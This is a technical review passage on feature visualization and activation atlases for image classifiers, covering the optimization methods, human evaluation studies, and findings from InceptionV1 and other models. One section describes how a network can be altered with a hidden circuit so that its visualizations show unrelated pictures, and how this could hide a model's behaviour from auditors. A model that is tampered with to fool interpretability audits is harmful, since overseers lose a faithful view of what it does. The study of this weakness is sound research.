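Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds up the waves, and $w \odot z$ multiplies each coefficient by a fixed weight that is larger for coarse waves. If a fine wave has a tenth of the weight of a coarse one, the same change in its coefficient alters the image a tenth as much. Fine detail can still appear, but only if the gradient consistently points towards it. Red, green and blue tend to rise and fall together in photographs, so the program optimizes three combinations of them that are uncorrelated in the training images.

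This change of variables affects only the route the program takes, not which images are possible or how they score, but the resulting pictures look quite different. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not tell whether the new route reaches the same images faster or leads to different images.

### The objective for an atlas

A picture for an atlas has to represent a whole activation vector, usually the average of the vectors in one cell. Generating an image from an activation vector is called feature inversion. Let $v$ be the target vector and $h$ the vector that the current image produces at one position. The simplest objective is the dot product $h \cdot v$, but this can be large just because $h$ is long, even if it points in a rather different direction. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* therefore multiplies the dot product by a power of the cosine of the angle between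 the two vectors:

$$\frac{(h\cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)^{n}} = (h\cdot v)\,\cos^{n}(h,v)$$

Suppose the target is (1, 0), with the first neuron active and the second silent. One image produces (10, 10) and another produces (8, 1).

| Activation vector $h$ | Dot product | Cosine | Dot product × cosine² |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | 10 | 0.71 | 5.0 |
| (8, 1) | 8 | 0.99 | 7.9 |

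The plain dot product ranks the first image higher, even though that image activates the unwanted neuron as strongly as the wanted one. With $n = 2$, the second image ranks higher.

The length of the target doesn't affect which image scores highest. Replacing (1, 0) with (5, 0) multiplies every score by five and leaves the ranking unchanged. Two cells whose averages point in the same direction therefore have the same highest-scoring image, even if the activations in one of them are much weaker.

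### Whitening activation space

Angles can be misleading when some neurons have much larger activations than others. Suppose one neuron typically varies by about 10 and another by about 1, and the target is (10, 1), a normal amount of both. An image that produces (10, 0) lacks the second neuron's pattern, yet its cosine with the target is 0.995. If the program first divides each activation by the amount that neuron typically varies, the vectors become (1, 1) and (1, 0), and the cosine drops to 0.71.

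Whitening does this for all neurons at once and also removes the correlations between them. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which measures how the activations vary together, whitening multiplies every vector by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$. The dot product $h \cdot v$ then becomes $h^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v$. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* reports that whitening can improve the pictures and that the reason is not fully clear. Part of the reason may be that, without whitening, large activations outweigh small ones, as in the example.

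### Exemplars

An exemplar is a real input that activates a neuron or feature strongly, or whose activation vector lies in the region of interest. Exemplars can be found by searching a dataset, without optimization, and a few of them can reveal variety that a single generated image hides. For example, the generated image for unit 143 of layer mixed4a contains two eyes and downward curves, which suggests the top of a dog's head. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated several images at once, with a reward for differences between them, some had no eyes, and fur seemed to be the common element. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur. However, rewarding differences can also add unrelated details, such as eyes.

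Photographs have the opposite problem of including too much. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear in dogs' faces, so a row of dog photographs cannot show whether a neuron responds to the eye or the whole face. Generated images are meant to separate what activates the neuron from what merely appears alongside it. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that similar-looking examples also don't establish that the rest of the network uses the feature. Testing that requires changing the feature and measuring the effect on the output.

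Exemplars usually come from the top of a feature's activation range. If that range runs from 0 to 10, the nine strongest examples may all lie above 9, while most of the inputs that activate the feature lie below 3. The nine strongest can share an obvious theme that the weaker ones lack. Sampling exemplars from several activation levels would reveal this difference. That is easy to do with a dataset, but optimization normally produces only examples with extreme activations.

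### Labels written by a language model

To label a language model's features, researchers often have another language model read the examples that activate each feature most strongly and write a short description of what they share. Marcílio-Jr and Eler generate their explanations this way. According to *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), the language model can also test the explanation it has written. This approach came later to image models. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) still described vision as lacking an equivalent automatic method and used datasets with ready-made attributes instead.

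A label has the same faults as the examples it is based on. If they cover only the top of the range, so does the label, and if they share an irrelevant background, the label may name the background. A label also makes exceptions harder to notice. Someone who looks at nine photographs may notice that two don't fit, but someone who reads only the phrase "animal fur" can't.

### Do the pictures help people predict activations?

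If a picture explains what a neuron responds to, studying it should help people predict the neuron's activation on new images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on InceptionV1 with the 2017 method in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Each participant studied reference images for one channel (one neuron applied at every position), including some that activated it strongly and some very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more strongly. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

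In the first experiment, 10 participants chose correctly in 82% of trials with generated images and 92% with photographs, and they were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without reference images, they did little better than chance. A second experiment with 23 participants found no significant difference between experts and lay people, so a lack of training alone does not explain why the generated images were harder to read. Participants did little better with carefully chosen channels than with random ones.

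An atlas cell shows one generated image and no contrasting example with a low activation. The second experiment included a similar condition, a single strongly activating image, and accuracy fell to 65% for a generated image and 73% for a photograph. These experiments used single channels, whereas an atlas shows combinations of neurons, so the figures may not carry over exactly. They still suggest that a single generated image is weak evidence.

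Photographs might have had an unfair advantage, since the participants also had to judge photographs. Generated images supposedly help by isolating what causes a channel to activate, and Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this more directly with a different task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a strongly activating photograph and covered a different square in each. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the channel more strongly, and doing this well required knowing which part of the photograph mattered.

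The study used 323 crowd workers and two of its authors as experts. Crowd workers were right in about 67% of trials with generated images, and in 66% to 67% with photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except the important patch. Without reference images, they were right in 60%. Someone who knew nothing about the network could have reached 63% by always choosing the copy whose hidden patch had less contrast. The experts scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers. Generated images helped a little, but the study found no sign that they isolated causes better than photographs did.

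Both studies used InceptionV1, the network on which researchers had mainly developed the method. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the choice between two photographs for 767 units across nine models and collected more than 130,000 responses. Example photographs helped participants more than generated images did in every model where both were tested. Newer and more accurate models were no easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the most recent ones were somewhat harder.

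Their most important result for maps is that people learned to recognize a unit's strongest inputs without learning much about its ordinary ones. In the standard task, the two photographs came from the extreme ends of a unit's activations. A slightly harder version, run on two of the models, drew the photographs from around the 99th percentile and kept the same reference images. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references, and almost to chance with generated images. The units' activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, so the less extreme photographs did not seem to belong to a separate kind of behaviour.

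### Networks altered to produce false pictures

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that the pictures can be entirely unrelated to what a network does with photographs. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that exploits the difference between generated images and photographs. The two look so different, at every stage from noise to finished picture, that a simple classifier told them apart with 99.49% accuracy.

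Suppose unit $F$ responds to feathers and unit $D$ to donuts. The classifier's output $E$ is 1 for a photograph and 0 for a generated image, and $k$ is a very large number. The altered network replaces $F$ with a new unit $A$:

$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(F - k(1-E)\big)$$

For a photograph, $E = 1$, so the first term is zero and $A = F$. For a generated image, $E = 0$, so the second term is zero and $A = D$. The unit responds to feathers in photographs, but visualizing it produces a picture of a donut. Geirhos and colleagues could rearrange the pictures of the whole output layer, or make them show the Mona Lisa, by adding this circuit to every output unit. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

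A second trick, which needs no classifier, adds units that stay at zero for every training image and become active only at the extreme activations that optimization reaches. In another network, ResNet-50, it made the pictures for all 512 units of one layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy. A company could in principle use such tricks to hide a model's behaviour from an auditor who relied on these pictures.

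Most people who make atlases have no reason to suspect that their network has been tampered with, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. They generated an image for each class and compared its activations in every layer with those of real photographs. Through the first two thirds of the network, the activations for photographs of a class differed about as much from those for the generated image of that class as from those for photographs of other classes. Their similarity to the generated image's activations rose only in the last third. The network therefore processes a generated image of a cat largely differently from a photograph of a cat, even though both activate the "cat" output.

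This result applies less directly to an atlas, whose pictures are optimized to match an average of activation vectors recorded from real images rather than to maximize a logit. Although the target comes from real inputs, the earlier layers may still process the generated picture differently from a photograph.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing a function's highest and lowest points reveals very little about the rest of it. For inputs from 0 to 1, $x$ and $x^{10}$ both have a minimum of 0 at input 0 and a maximum of 1 at input 1. At 0.8, the first is 0.8 and the second is about 0.11, so someone who knew only the extremes could not tell the functions apart. The proof shows that no method of predicting from the extremes is guaranteed to beat guessing the midpoint for every possible neural network. It leaves open that the pictures are often informative in practice, and Geirhos and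 colleagues recommend them for exploring a network and forming hypotheses, but not for confirming them.

### Methods for newer and deeper models

The 2017 method works poorly on many later networks, where fine noise returns in spite of the random shifts and rotations. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that its pictures for a vision transformer, a newer type of image model, contained far more energy in fine waves than photographs do. Their method, MACO, prevents this by construction. Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its crests fall. MACO fixes the magnitudes $r$ at their average over ImageNet and optimizes only the phases $\varphi$:

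$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r\,e^{i\varphi}\big)$$

Fel and colleagues chose phase because people rely on it much more than on magnitude to recognize objects. MACO needs 256 steps, with only two random changes per step, cropping and added noise. When MACO made pictures for one deep network, six other classifiers assigned 82% to 97% of them to the intended class, compared with 20% to 64% for the 2017 method.

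Fel and colleagues also ran the test with covered squares on 174 people, using output units of three networks. People chose significantly better with MACO's pictures than with those from the 2017 method, which did not help significantly more than having no pictures. The vision transformer was still the hardest network to predict. The study did not include photographs as references, so it doesn't overturn the earlier finding that photographs work as well or better. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic picture is not necessarily a good explanation. If a network relies on some unnatural fine pattern, a method that forbids such patterns will hide it.

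*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) reported that MACO still produces repetitive, hard-to-read patterns on modern networks. Its program collects real images of a class, or real patches that strongly activate a neuron, and records how the activations in several layers are distributed. It then optimizes an image until its activations have a similar distribution, instead of maximizing them. For inner neurons, the program also weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the target, because a neuron for birds' beaks, for example, may often be active in images with grass.

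ResNet-50 assigned 99.9% of VITAL's pictures to the right class, and 29% of MACO's. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, recognized 67% of VITAL's pictures and 13% of MACO's, compared with 69% of real photographs. In a study with 58 people, free descriptions of VITAL's pictures were much closer to the correct class. But the study's three main tasks tested whether people could recognize or match the pictures, not whether they could predict activations. Because VITAL starts from real images, its pictures share some of the weaknesses of exemplars, including the focus on the highest activations.

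Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They released their data to help others automate the work. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reports that one automated measure, which replaces human judgement with a computed similarity between images, agrees reasonably well with the human results. The paper attributes most of the differences between models to a minority of very hard units.

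*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) gives the task to a language model instead. GPT-5.6-Terra receives an explanation of an SAE feature and predicts which of two images activates it more, with 5,000 pairs for each combination of dataset and image model. The explanation can be a written description, a set of top exemplars, or exemplars and the least activating images. Another version adds reconstructions of the exemplars with the feature turned up and down, to show the effect of changing it.

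## Building an activation atlas step by step

To build an activation atlas, researchers project activation vectors onto a map, average the vectors that land close together, and then apply feature visualization to the averages. Shan Carter and four colleagues at Google and OpenAI describe the procedure in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*.

### The procedure

To make an atlas of one layer of InceptionV1:

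1. Pick a million images at random from ImageNet's training set.
2. Run each image through the network. At the chosen layer, pick one position at random, away from the edges, and record its activation vector $h_i$.
3. Estimate how much $h_i$ raised or lowered the logit of each of the 1,000 classes. These 1,000 numbers form the attribution vector.
4. Project the million activation vectors onto the plane with UMAP.
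5. Draw a square grid over the plane.
6. In each cell, average the activation vectors and, separately, the attribution vectors.
7. Use feature visualization to generate an image that matches the cell's average activation vector.
8. Put the image in the cell's place, drawn larger if more vectors fell there, and label it with the class that has the highest average attribution.

At mixed4c, a million vectors could also come from about 5,100 whole photographs, with 196 positions each. But the sample would be much less varied, because the positions in one photograph overlap and show the same scene. Carter and colleagues avoid the edges because filters there reach past the border of the image, which makes the activations partly reflect the border itself.

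*Simple Activation Atlas*, a notebook that reproduces the method on a smaller scale, uses 100,000 vectors from layer mixed4c. UMAP compares them by angle, with 20 neighbours per point and a min_dist of 0.01. The grid is 20 by 20 cells, and cells with ten or fewer vectors are left blank. Each picture is 80 pixels wide and takes 512 optimization steps, with the cosine in the objective raised to the fourth power.

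Before drawing the grid, the notebook moves any point far outside the bulk of the map to the border, so the outermost cells can contain outliers that have little in common. The notebook whitens activation space only when it generates the pictures. UMAP works with the original vectors, so neurons with large activations affect where a vector lands more than how its cell looks.

The size of a picture reflects how many sampled positions landed in its cell. That number depends on how common the pattern is in the photographs and on how tightly UMAP packed that part of the map.

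Readable pictures in an activation atlas depend on the network's training, not only on the steps used to make the atlas. Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, applied the procedure to a small convolutional network that they had not trained. The UMAP layout had no clusters and the pictures were not interpretable, although neighbouring cells did tend to respond to images of similar colour. They also made an atlas directly from the pixels of the MNIST digits, without a network. The digits still formed clusters, so on an easy dataset some of the clustering comes from the images themselves. However, these clusters were less well separated than in a trained network, and the pictures were harder to read.

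### Averaging and grid size

Suppose four activation vectors fall in one cell. Three are (10, 0) and one is (0, 10). Their average is

$$\frac{3\,(10,\,0) + (0,\,10)}{4} = (7.5,\; 2.5)$$

No input produced this vector, and the nearest vector that an input did produce is 3.5 away. A picture generated from the average may combine the two patterns as if the network had detected both at the same position, which it never did. If the cell contained 99 vectors of the first kind and one of the second, the average would be (9.9, 0.1) and the rarer pattern would vanish from the picture.

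One way to measure the mixing is to divide the squared length of the average by the average squared length of the vectors. Identical vectors give a ratio of 1. The cell in the example gives 62.5 / 100, or 0.625. A viewer can't tell from a picture's size or label whether the ratio is high or low.

A finer grid might put the two kinds of vector in different cells, and each picture would then match real activations. This works only if UMAP placed the two kinds at different positions.

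Finer grids also leave fewer vectors to average in each cell. The interactive atlas on Distill offers five grid sizes, and an automatic setting. If the vectors were spread evenly, the cells would contain these numbers:

| Grid | Cells | Vectors per cell, from 1,000,000 | Vectors per cell, from 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 400 | 2,500 | 250 |
| 40 × 40 | 1,600 | 625 | 63 |
| 80 × 80 | 6,400 | 156 | 16 |
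| 160 × 160 | 25,600 | 39 | 4 |
| 320 × 320 | 102,400 | 10 | 1 |

Real maps have dense clumps and empty areas, so the counts vary a lot around these figures. With about one vector per cell, there is hardly any averaging, and each picture reflects the peculiarities of a single photograph. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* compares choosing the grid size to choosing the width of the bars in a histogram. The choice is somewhat arbitrary, and a bad one can hide important features in the averages. In some of the article's atlases, cells split into smaller ones as the viewer zooms in.

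Images made from averaged activations can still be recognizable. In *Class visualizations and activation atlases for computational pathology*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) made atlases of UNI, a vision transformer for microscope images of tissue. UNI produced one vector per image, so they did not need to sample positions. Four pathologists named the tissue type shown in each cell of a 10 by 10 atlas. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.58, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

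The preprint of the same study, *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), reports that pathologists' agreement had a kappa of 0.75 for real tissue images and 0.31 for images optimized to maximize a class logit. The pathologists agreed more on the atlas pictures, whose targets came from real activations, than on the pictures of a class, but less than on real tissue. In atlases of cancer images, kappa was 0.82 for broad groups of cancers and 0.11 for their subclasses. Averaging is probably not the only cause of that drop, because the pathologists also agreed less about real images when the classes were finer.

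### How a cell gets its class label

The label on a cell is the class that its vectors support most, on average. For an activation vector $h$ and a class $c$, the attribution is

$$a_c = h \cdot \nabla_h\, \mathrm{logit}_c$$

For each neuron, the gradient $\nabla_h\,\mathrm{logit}_c$ gives the rate at which the logit rises as that neuron's activation increases. Multiplying each activation by its rate and adding the products estimates the vector's total effect on the logit.

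At mixed5b, the last module, the estimate is exact. The network averages the 49 vectors at that layer and multiplies the result by fixed weights, so the logit is a constant plus the sum of the 49 attributions. At earlier layers, the formula treats everything that follows as linear, so the estimated effect can be the wrong size. Suppose a later neuron outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(h - 3)$ and the logit equals that output. If $h = 4$, the rate is 1 and the attribution is 4, but setting $h$ to zero would lower the logit by only 1.

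Another problem is that max pooling, which InceptionV1 uses between some layers, makes attributions noisier. It keeps the largest of several neighbouring activations and discards the others, so the gradient for a discarded activation is zero even if it was only slightly smaller than the largest. To reduce this noise, Carter and colleagues replace max pooling with a smooth approximation when they compute the gradient.

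The gradient at these earlier layers also depends on the rest of the image. For example, the vector (3, 1) might represent a sandy texture. In a photograph with water nearby, the gradient for "sandbar" could be (0.4, −0.2), which gives an attribution of 1.0. In a photograph of a desert, it could be (−0.3, 0.1), which gives −0.8. The average is only 0.1. A cell's label comes from averages like this over all the photographs whose vectors fell in that cell, so it describes the cell's typical effect across many contexts.

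In early layers this average is close to zero for every class, because a simple texture supports different classes in different surroundings. But the cell is still labeled with whichever of the 1,000 classes has the highest average. If the averages were independent random noise, the largest of 1,000 would typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above zero, so even a clear winner could be due to chance. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes the top classes in early layers as fairly arbitrary and some labels at mixed4c as still chaotic, so the size of the attribution is a better guide than the class name alone.

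A label can also be reasonable without naming what the picture shows. At mixed4c, cells that show bare ground have labels such as "doormat" and "ant", which are things found on the ground. The label names one output class that the pattern supports, and the same pattern may support dozens of others.

Gustav and colleagues compared labels based on attribution with the pathologists' labels. On the tissue atlas, the two agreed about as well as the pathologists agreed with one another. The match was worse for closely related cancers. The tissue task had only nine classes, so the wrong class was much less likely to have the highest attribution by chance than it would be with 1,000 classes.

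### Class activation atlases

A full atlas contains the patterns for every class. To see what supports a single class, such as "fireboat", a viewer can fade the cells with low attribution to that class. The relevant cells keep their places but may be scattered across the map. A class activation atlas instead discards the activation vectors that don't support the class, projects the rest again, and draws a new grid.

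Carter and colleagues describe two ways to choose which vectors to keep. The first keeps a vector if its attribution to the chosen class is higher than to any other class. The second keeps it if its attribution to the chosen class is large enough, even if its attribution to another class is higher. The table uses made-up attributions for the class "snorkel" and a threshold of 1.

| Pattern | Attribution to "snorkel" | Highest attribution to another class | Kept by strongest class | Kept by magnitude |
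|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diving mask | 2.1 | 0.8 | yes | yes |
| Plain water | 0.3 | 0.2 | yes | no |
| Tropical fish | 1.4 | 1.9 | no | yes |

The strongest-class filter keeps weak evidence such as backgrounds, but it misses the fish that often appear near snorkelers, because fish support another class more strongly. The magnitude filter includes the fish, but it loses the water and requires choosing a threshold. A pattern can therefore be missing from a class atlas even if the network uses it for that class.

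The atlas for "red fox" in Google's announcement of *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* contains pointed ears and white snouts surrounded by red fur, along with wooded and snowy backgrounds.

For class atlases, Carter and colleagues generally got better results with t-SNE than with UMAP. They suspect this is because the data are sparser, but report no measurements. Each vector has only one strongest class, so the first filter divides a million vectors into sets of 1,000 on average, or 2.5 vectors per cell on a 20 by 20 grid.

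Gustav and colleagues chose t-SNE even for full atlases. In their early trials, UMAP left empty areas between clusters, so there was less room to show gradual transitions. Those areas become blank cells on a grid.

To compare two similar classes, Carter and colleagues set each vector's horizontal position to the difference between its attributions to the two classes and used t-SNE only for the vertical position. Moving left or right therefore has the same meaning everywhere on the map, unlike on an ordinary atlas.

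*Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) adapts the atlas to a single feature. Each cell averages attribution vectors instead of activation vectors. An attribution vector describes how a layer excites or inhibits the feature. The method then runs each generated picture back through the network and colours its border by the feature's activation. A similar check on an ordinary atlas would show how well each picture reproduces the average it is meant to represent.

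### Limits that better engineering can reduce

Carter and colleagues found that 100,000 activations, a tenth of their usual sample, were often enough. This probably holds more for common patterns than for rare ones. A pattern that occurs at one position in 50,000 would appear about 20 times in a million vectors and twice in 100,000. The notebook leaves cells with ten or fewer vectors blank, so two vectors could never fill a cell of their own, and 20 could do so only if more than ten landed in the same cell. Larger samples help but require more computation.

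In 2019, an atlas took between several minutes and several hours to make. Finer grids take longer because each cell has its own picture. At 512 steps per picture, a full 20 by 20 grid takes about 205,000 steps, and a full 320 by 320 grid takes 52 million. Gustav and colleagues used 8,192 steps per picture, or about 819,000 for their smallest grid. Faster hardware or a faster way to generate images would shorten this time without changing what an atlas represents.

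A more serious limit, which Carter and colleagues acknowledge, is that an atlas depends on the projection settings. A new layout changes which vectors share a cell, and therefore the averages and the pictures, whereas on a map of photographs it would only move the photographs. The notebook doesn't fix UMAP's random seed, so even a second run with the same settings can produce somewhat different pictures. Making several atlases and keeping only the patterns that recur would reduce the risk of being misled by a single layout, but positions would still be hard to compare because nothing aligns one atlas with another.

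Carter and colleagues also tried replacing the grid with established clustering methods, including k-means and DBSCAN. K-means looks for a chosen number of centres such that every vector is close to one of them. With two centres, it would separate the (10, 0) vectors in the earlier example from the (0, 10) vector, wherever UMAP had put them. DBSCAN joins points that are connected through dense regions and leaves out isolated points. Its clusters can be long or curved, so the average of a cluster's vectors may fall outside the cluster.

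Carter and colleagues acknowledge that clustering methods like k-means find centres that are close to real activations by definition, while a grid cell's average may not be. They rejected clustering because its pictures were "subjectively worse and less interpretable". A grid also has the practical advantage of keeping its arrangement when a viewer zooms in. But they didn't report comparing the pictures quantitatively or with independent judges, and a picture that is easier to read isn't necessarily more faithful to the network. They leave the choice open and suggest a more principled clustering method might do better.

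*TopoAct* (2019) groups vectors into clusters in the original space instead of into grid cells. Beside the picture of each cluster's average, it shows up to 15 pictures made from individual vectors, so a viewer may notice when a cluster is mixed. A grid-based atlas could do the same for its cells.

### Limits of the method itself

An atlas shows only the activations that occur in its sample. Carter and colleagues sampled the training images because they wanted to know what the network had learned to recognize. If they had used only street scenes, however many, the map would contain no coral or sea lions, although the network's weights would be the same. For the same reason, an atlas made from ordinary photographs shows little about how a network responds to unusual or deliberately altered ones. Carter and colleagues also suggest using this dependence to study an unfamiliar dataset, by running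 it through a known network and treating the atlas as a summary of what the images contain.

Averaging loses information beyond what the projection has already lost. A finer grid or better clusters can reduce this loss but not eliminate it, because a single picture cannot show all the differences within a group.

Carter and colleagues discuss the loss of compositional structure at greater length than any other loss. A layer can combine a few patterns in many ways. Ten patterns that can each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations, and thirty give more than a billion. An atlas keeps the number manageable by showing only combinations that occur in the sample, but it doesn't show which patterns each one contains. If a layer has separate directions for fur, grass and snow, fur on grass and fur on snow may appear far apart on the map, with nothing to indicate that both contain the same fur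 direction. If no photograph in the sample has fur under water, the atlas has no cell for it, even though the layer could represent it by adding two directions it already has.

Carter and colleagues vaguely suspected that matrix factorization, which rewrites many vectors as combinations of a few shared ones, could recover some of this structure. Sparse autoencoders now do something similar. A map of their features shows fur, grass and snow as separate points, but doesn't show which of them occur together.

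## What atlases have shown about image models

The InceptionV1 atlases in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* suggest a progression from textures in the early layers, to parts that many classes share, to patterns that nearly match whole classes. The paper bases this account on looking at the pictures. Several later studies followed up what a map seemed to show with an experiment or a measurement in the original space.

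### From textures to classes in InceptionV1

At mixed3b, the cells show textures and simple patterns. At mixed4c, they show things like eyes, leaves and water, which support many classes. At mixed5b, the pictures are closer to the output classes. Carter and colleagues compared the areas that support "cabbage" at the three layers and found that the pictures became more specific and complex with depth. This is partly expected, because a position in a later layer covers more of the photograph and can include a whole object.

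The mixed4c atlas has animal heads in one corner, with eyes, fur and noses that could belong to many mammals. Fur and backs appear below them, followed by legs and feet on various kinds of ground, then bare ground, which gradually changes to beaches and water. The water cells support the labels "starfish" and "sea lion" as well as "seashore", although they show no animals. Lakes and oceans are mixed, with labels such as "lakeside" and "hippopotamus" among "starfish" and "stingray".

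The other side of the map has text and people. ImageNet has very few classes for people, but many of its photographs contain them. The cells that show people support classes for things they wear or use, such as "bow tie", "hammer" and "flute". Skin colour varies little in these cells, and Carter and colleagues suspect that this reflects the training photographs. Averaging within cells could also reduce the variation, but they tested neither explanation.

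Carter and colleagues also traced curved paths across the map. Along one, the number of fruits in the picture seems to increase. Others lead from a single person to a crowd, from water to rocky cliffs, and from sharp plants to blurry ones. The researchers warn that they drew these paths afterwards, on the flattened layout, and don't know how the paths run in activation space. For example, if the distances between the average vectors of neighboring cells on a five-cell path were 1, 1, 9 and 1, the path would look even on the map but cross a large gap in activation space.

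The map also changes from layer to layer. Mixed4a has a vague mammal-like area, while mixed4b separates animals from people, with some fruit and food between them. By mixed4e, the map has many narrow "peninsulas" for specific things. But each layer is laid out separately, so some of these changes could come from the projection.

### Two cases: "sandbar" and "fireboat"

At mixed4c, sand and water appear in different cells, and both strongly support the class "sandbar". At mixed5b, a single picture seems to show both. Carter and colleagues interpret this as the network combining two concepts into a new one. That is plausible, since a position at mixed5b can cover both sand and water, but averaging separate vectors for sand and water could produce a similar blend.

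The classes "fireboat" and "streetcar" both have windows. At mixed4d, three groups of cells support "fireboat", showing windows, cranes and water. The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly, so they can't make the network choose "fireboat" over "streetcar". The surroundings seem to make the difference, with water for "fireboat" and buildings for "streetcar". The following made-up attributions show how this could work.

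| Pattern | Attribution to "fireboat" | Attribution to "streetcar" |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Crane | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Water | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| Buildings | −0.3 | 0.9 |

A photograph with windows, a crane and water scores 2.7 for "fireboat" and 0.9 for "streetcar". One with windows and buildings scores 0.7 for "fireboat" and 2.3 for "streetcar".

This explanation is a hypothesis. Carter and colleagues picked the example by hand, and the attributions at mixed4d are linear estimates. Removing the water from photographs of fireboats would test the explanation more directly. The researchers tested similar hypotheses about other pairs of classes by pasting patches into photographs.

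### Wide and narrow networks

Gilboa and Gur-Ari used atlases to compare two convolutional networks they had trained on the MNIST digits, one with 20 neurons in its second-to-last layer and the other with 2,048. Both networks reached 99.0% accuracy, and both maps had a cluster for each digit. But only the wider network's map had smaller groups within the clusters, such as 4s with a closed top, 2s with a loop and 7s with a crossing line. The wider network's individual neurons produced less digit-like pictures than the narrower network's did.

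They then shifted the digits sideways by every possible amount, so that whatever left one edge reappeared at the other. On the wide network's map, each digit formed a ring, and position around the ring matched the size of the shift. The narrow network's map did not clearly show the shift. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the wide network's map separated cars by colour and horses by the direction they faced.

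These maps suggested that wide networks keep information that their task doesn't require. To test this, Gilboa and Gur-Ari trained networks on one task, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer on another task. In one experiment, the first task was to predict the shift and the second was to recognize the digit. The networks ranged from one hidden layer of 2,000 neurons to 20 layers of 250, with roughly the same number of weights. Wider networks were about as accurate as narrower ones on the first task but substantially more accurate on the second. The result was similar for networks first trained to recognize three broad categories of photographs and then retrained to distinguish the classes within each category.

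The experiments support the general hypothesis but don't confirm every pattern on the maps. In the digit experiment, some of the gain came from removing a bottleneck, since accuracy rose fastest until the width reached 784, the number of pixels. The experiment tested networks trained on shifts, but the ring on the map came from a network trained on digits. It also doesn't show that closed 4s form a separate group in the original space.

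### Units that detect watermarks

Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, mapped the units of a layer instead of its activation vectors. They were looking for units that had learned something irrelevant to the task, such as watermarks, and expected these to be outliers. Their method generates several images that strongly excite each unit and records how every unit in the layer responds to them. If $r_i$ is the list of average responses to unit $i$'s images, the distance between two units is

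$$d_{ij} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\cos(r_i, r_j)}{2}}$$

Suppose a layer has three units, and the images for these units produce the responses (9, 6, 0), (6, 9, 0) and (0, 1, 9). The first two units are 0.20 apart, and the first and third are 0.69 apart. UMAP turns these distances into a map that Bykov and colleagues call a representation atlas.

The method needs no photographs, which helps when a model's training data are secret. For example, one unit in CLIP, the model that matches images with text, responds to *Star Wars*. ImageNet has no *Star Wars* pictures, so the ImageNet photographs that activate the unit most strongly are misleading, but the generated image shows the theme.

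An outlier-detection program flagged about 1% of the 512 units in a layer of the classifier ResNet18. The images generated for one of them, neuron 154, contained shapes like Chinese characters. To test whether the neuron responded to such characters, Bykov and colleagues added random ones to ordinary images and compared its responses with and without them. The neuron's AUC was 0.94, meaning that a randomly chosen image with the characters would activate it more strongly than a randomly chosen image without them 94% of the time. Its nearest neighbours also responded to the characters.

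The program worked directly from the distances, so it would have found neuron 154 without a map. Maps were more useful for showing groups. In another classifier, MobileNetV2, a map showed a distinct cluster of units, and the watermark test confirmed that they were sensitive to Chinese characters.

Bykov and colleagues also found a detector for Latin text in DenseNet121, but only after they raised the share of flagged units from 1% to 3.5%. Its AUC was 0.84 before they retrained the whole network on chest X-rays and 0.81 afterwards. The unit therefore still detects text, but these scores don't measure how much the text affects a diagnosis.

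An outlier is not necessarily a fault. In CLIP, the strongest outlier responded to white backgrounds, while the other five seemed to respond to rare but natural subjects. The method can also miss a fault that affects many units, because those units would no longer be outliers. Bykov and colleagues inspected the clusters in the CLIP map and found units for India, China and Japan close together.

### What inhibits a feature

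The feature attribution atlas in *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* maps the reasons a feature is active or inactive. Very negative inputs to a unit reveal little about the purpose of its negative weights, because ReLU turns every negative total into zero. Images that both excite and inhibit the feature are more informative. For example, if the positive attributions total 5 and the negative ones total −4.5, the activation is about 0.5, but it would be about 5 without inhibition.

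To make an atlas of one feature, the method takes 100,000 training images, keeps the 10,000 with the largest attribution vectors, and arranges these vectors with UMAP. Smooth image areas seem to inhibit unit 9 of mixed3b. The unit is only moderately active where excitation and inhibition meet in the atlas, and the paper concludes that inhibition prevents a stronger response to these images.

This conclusion comes from reading the atlas, but the paper did test the assumption that attributions add up to the activation. For 20 randomly chosen classes in several models, the total attribution correlated almost perfectly with the logit at most layers, though not at the pixel level.

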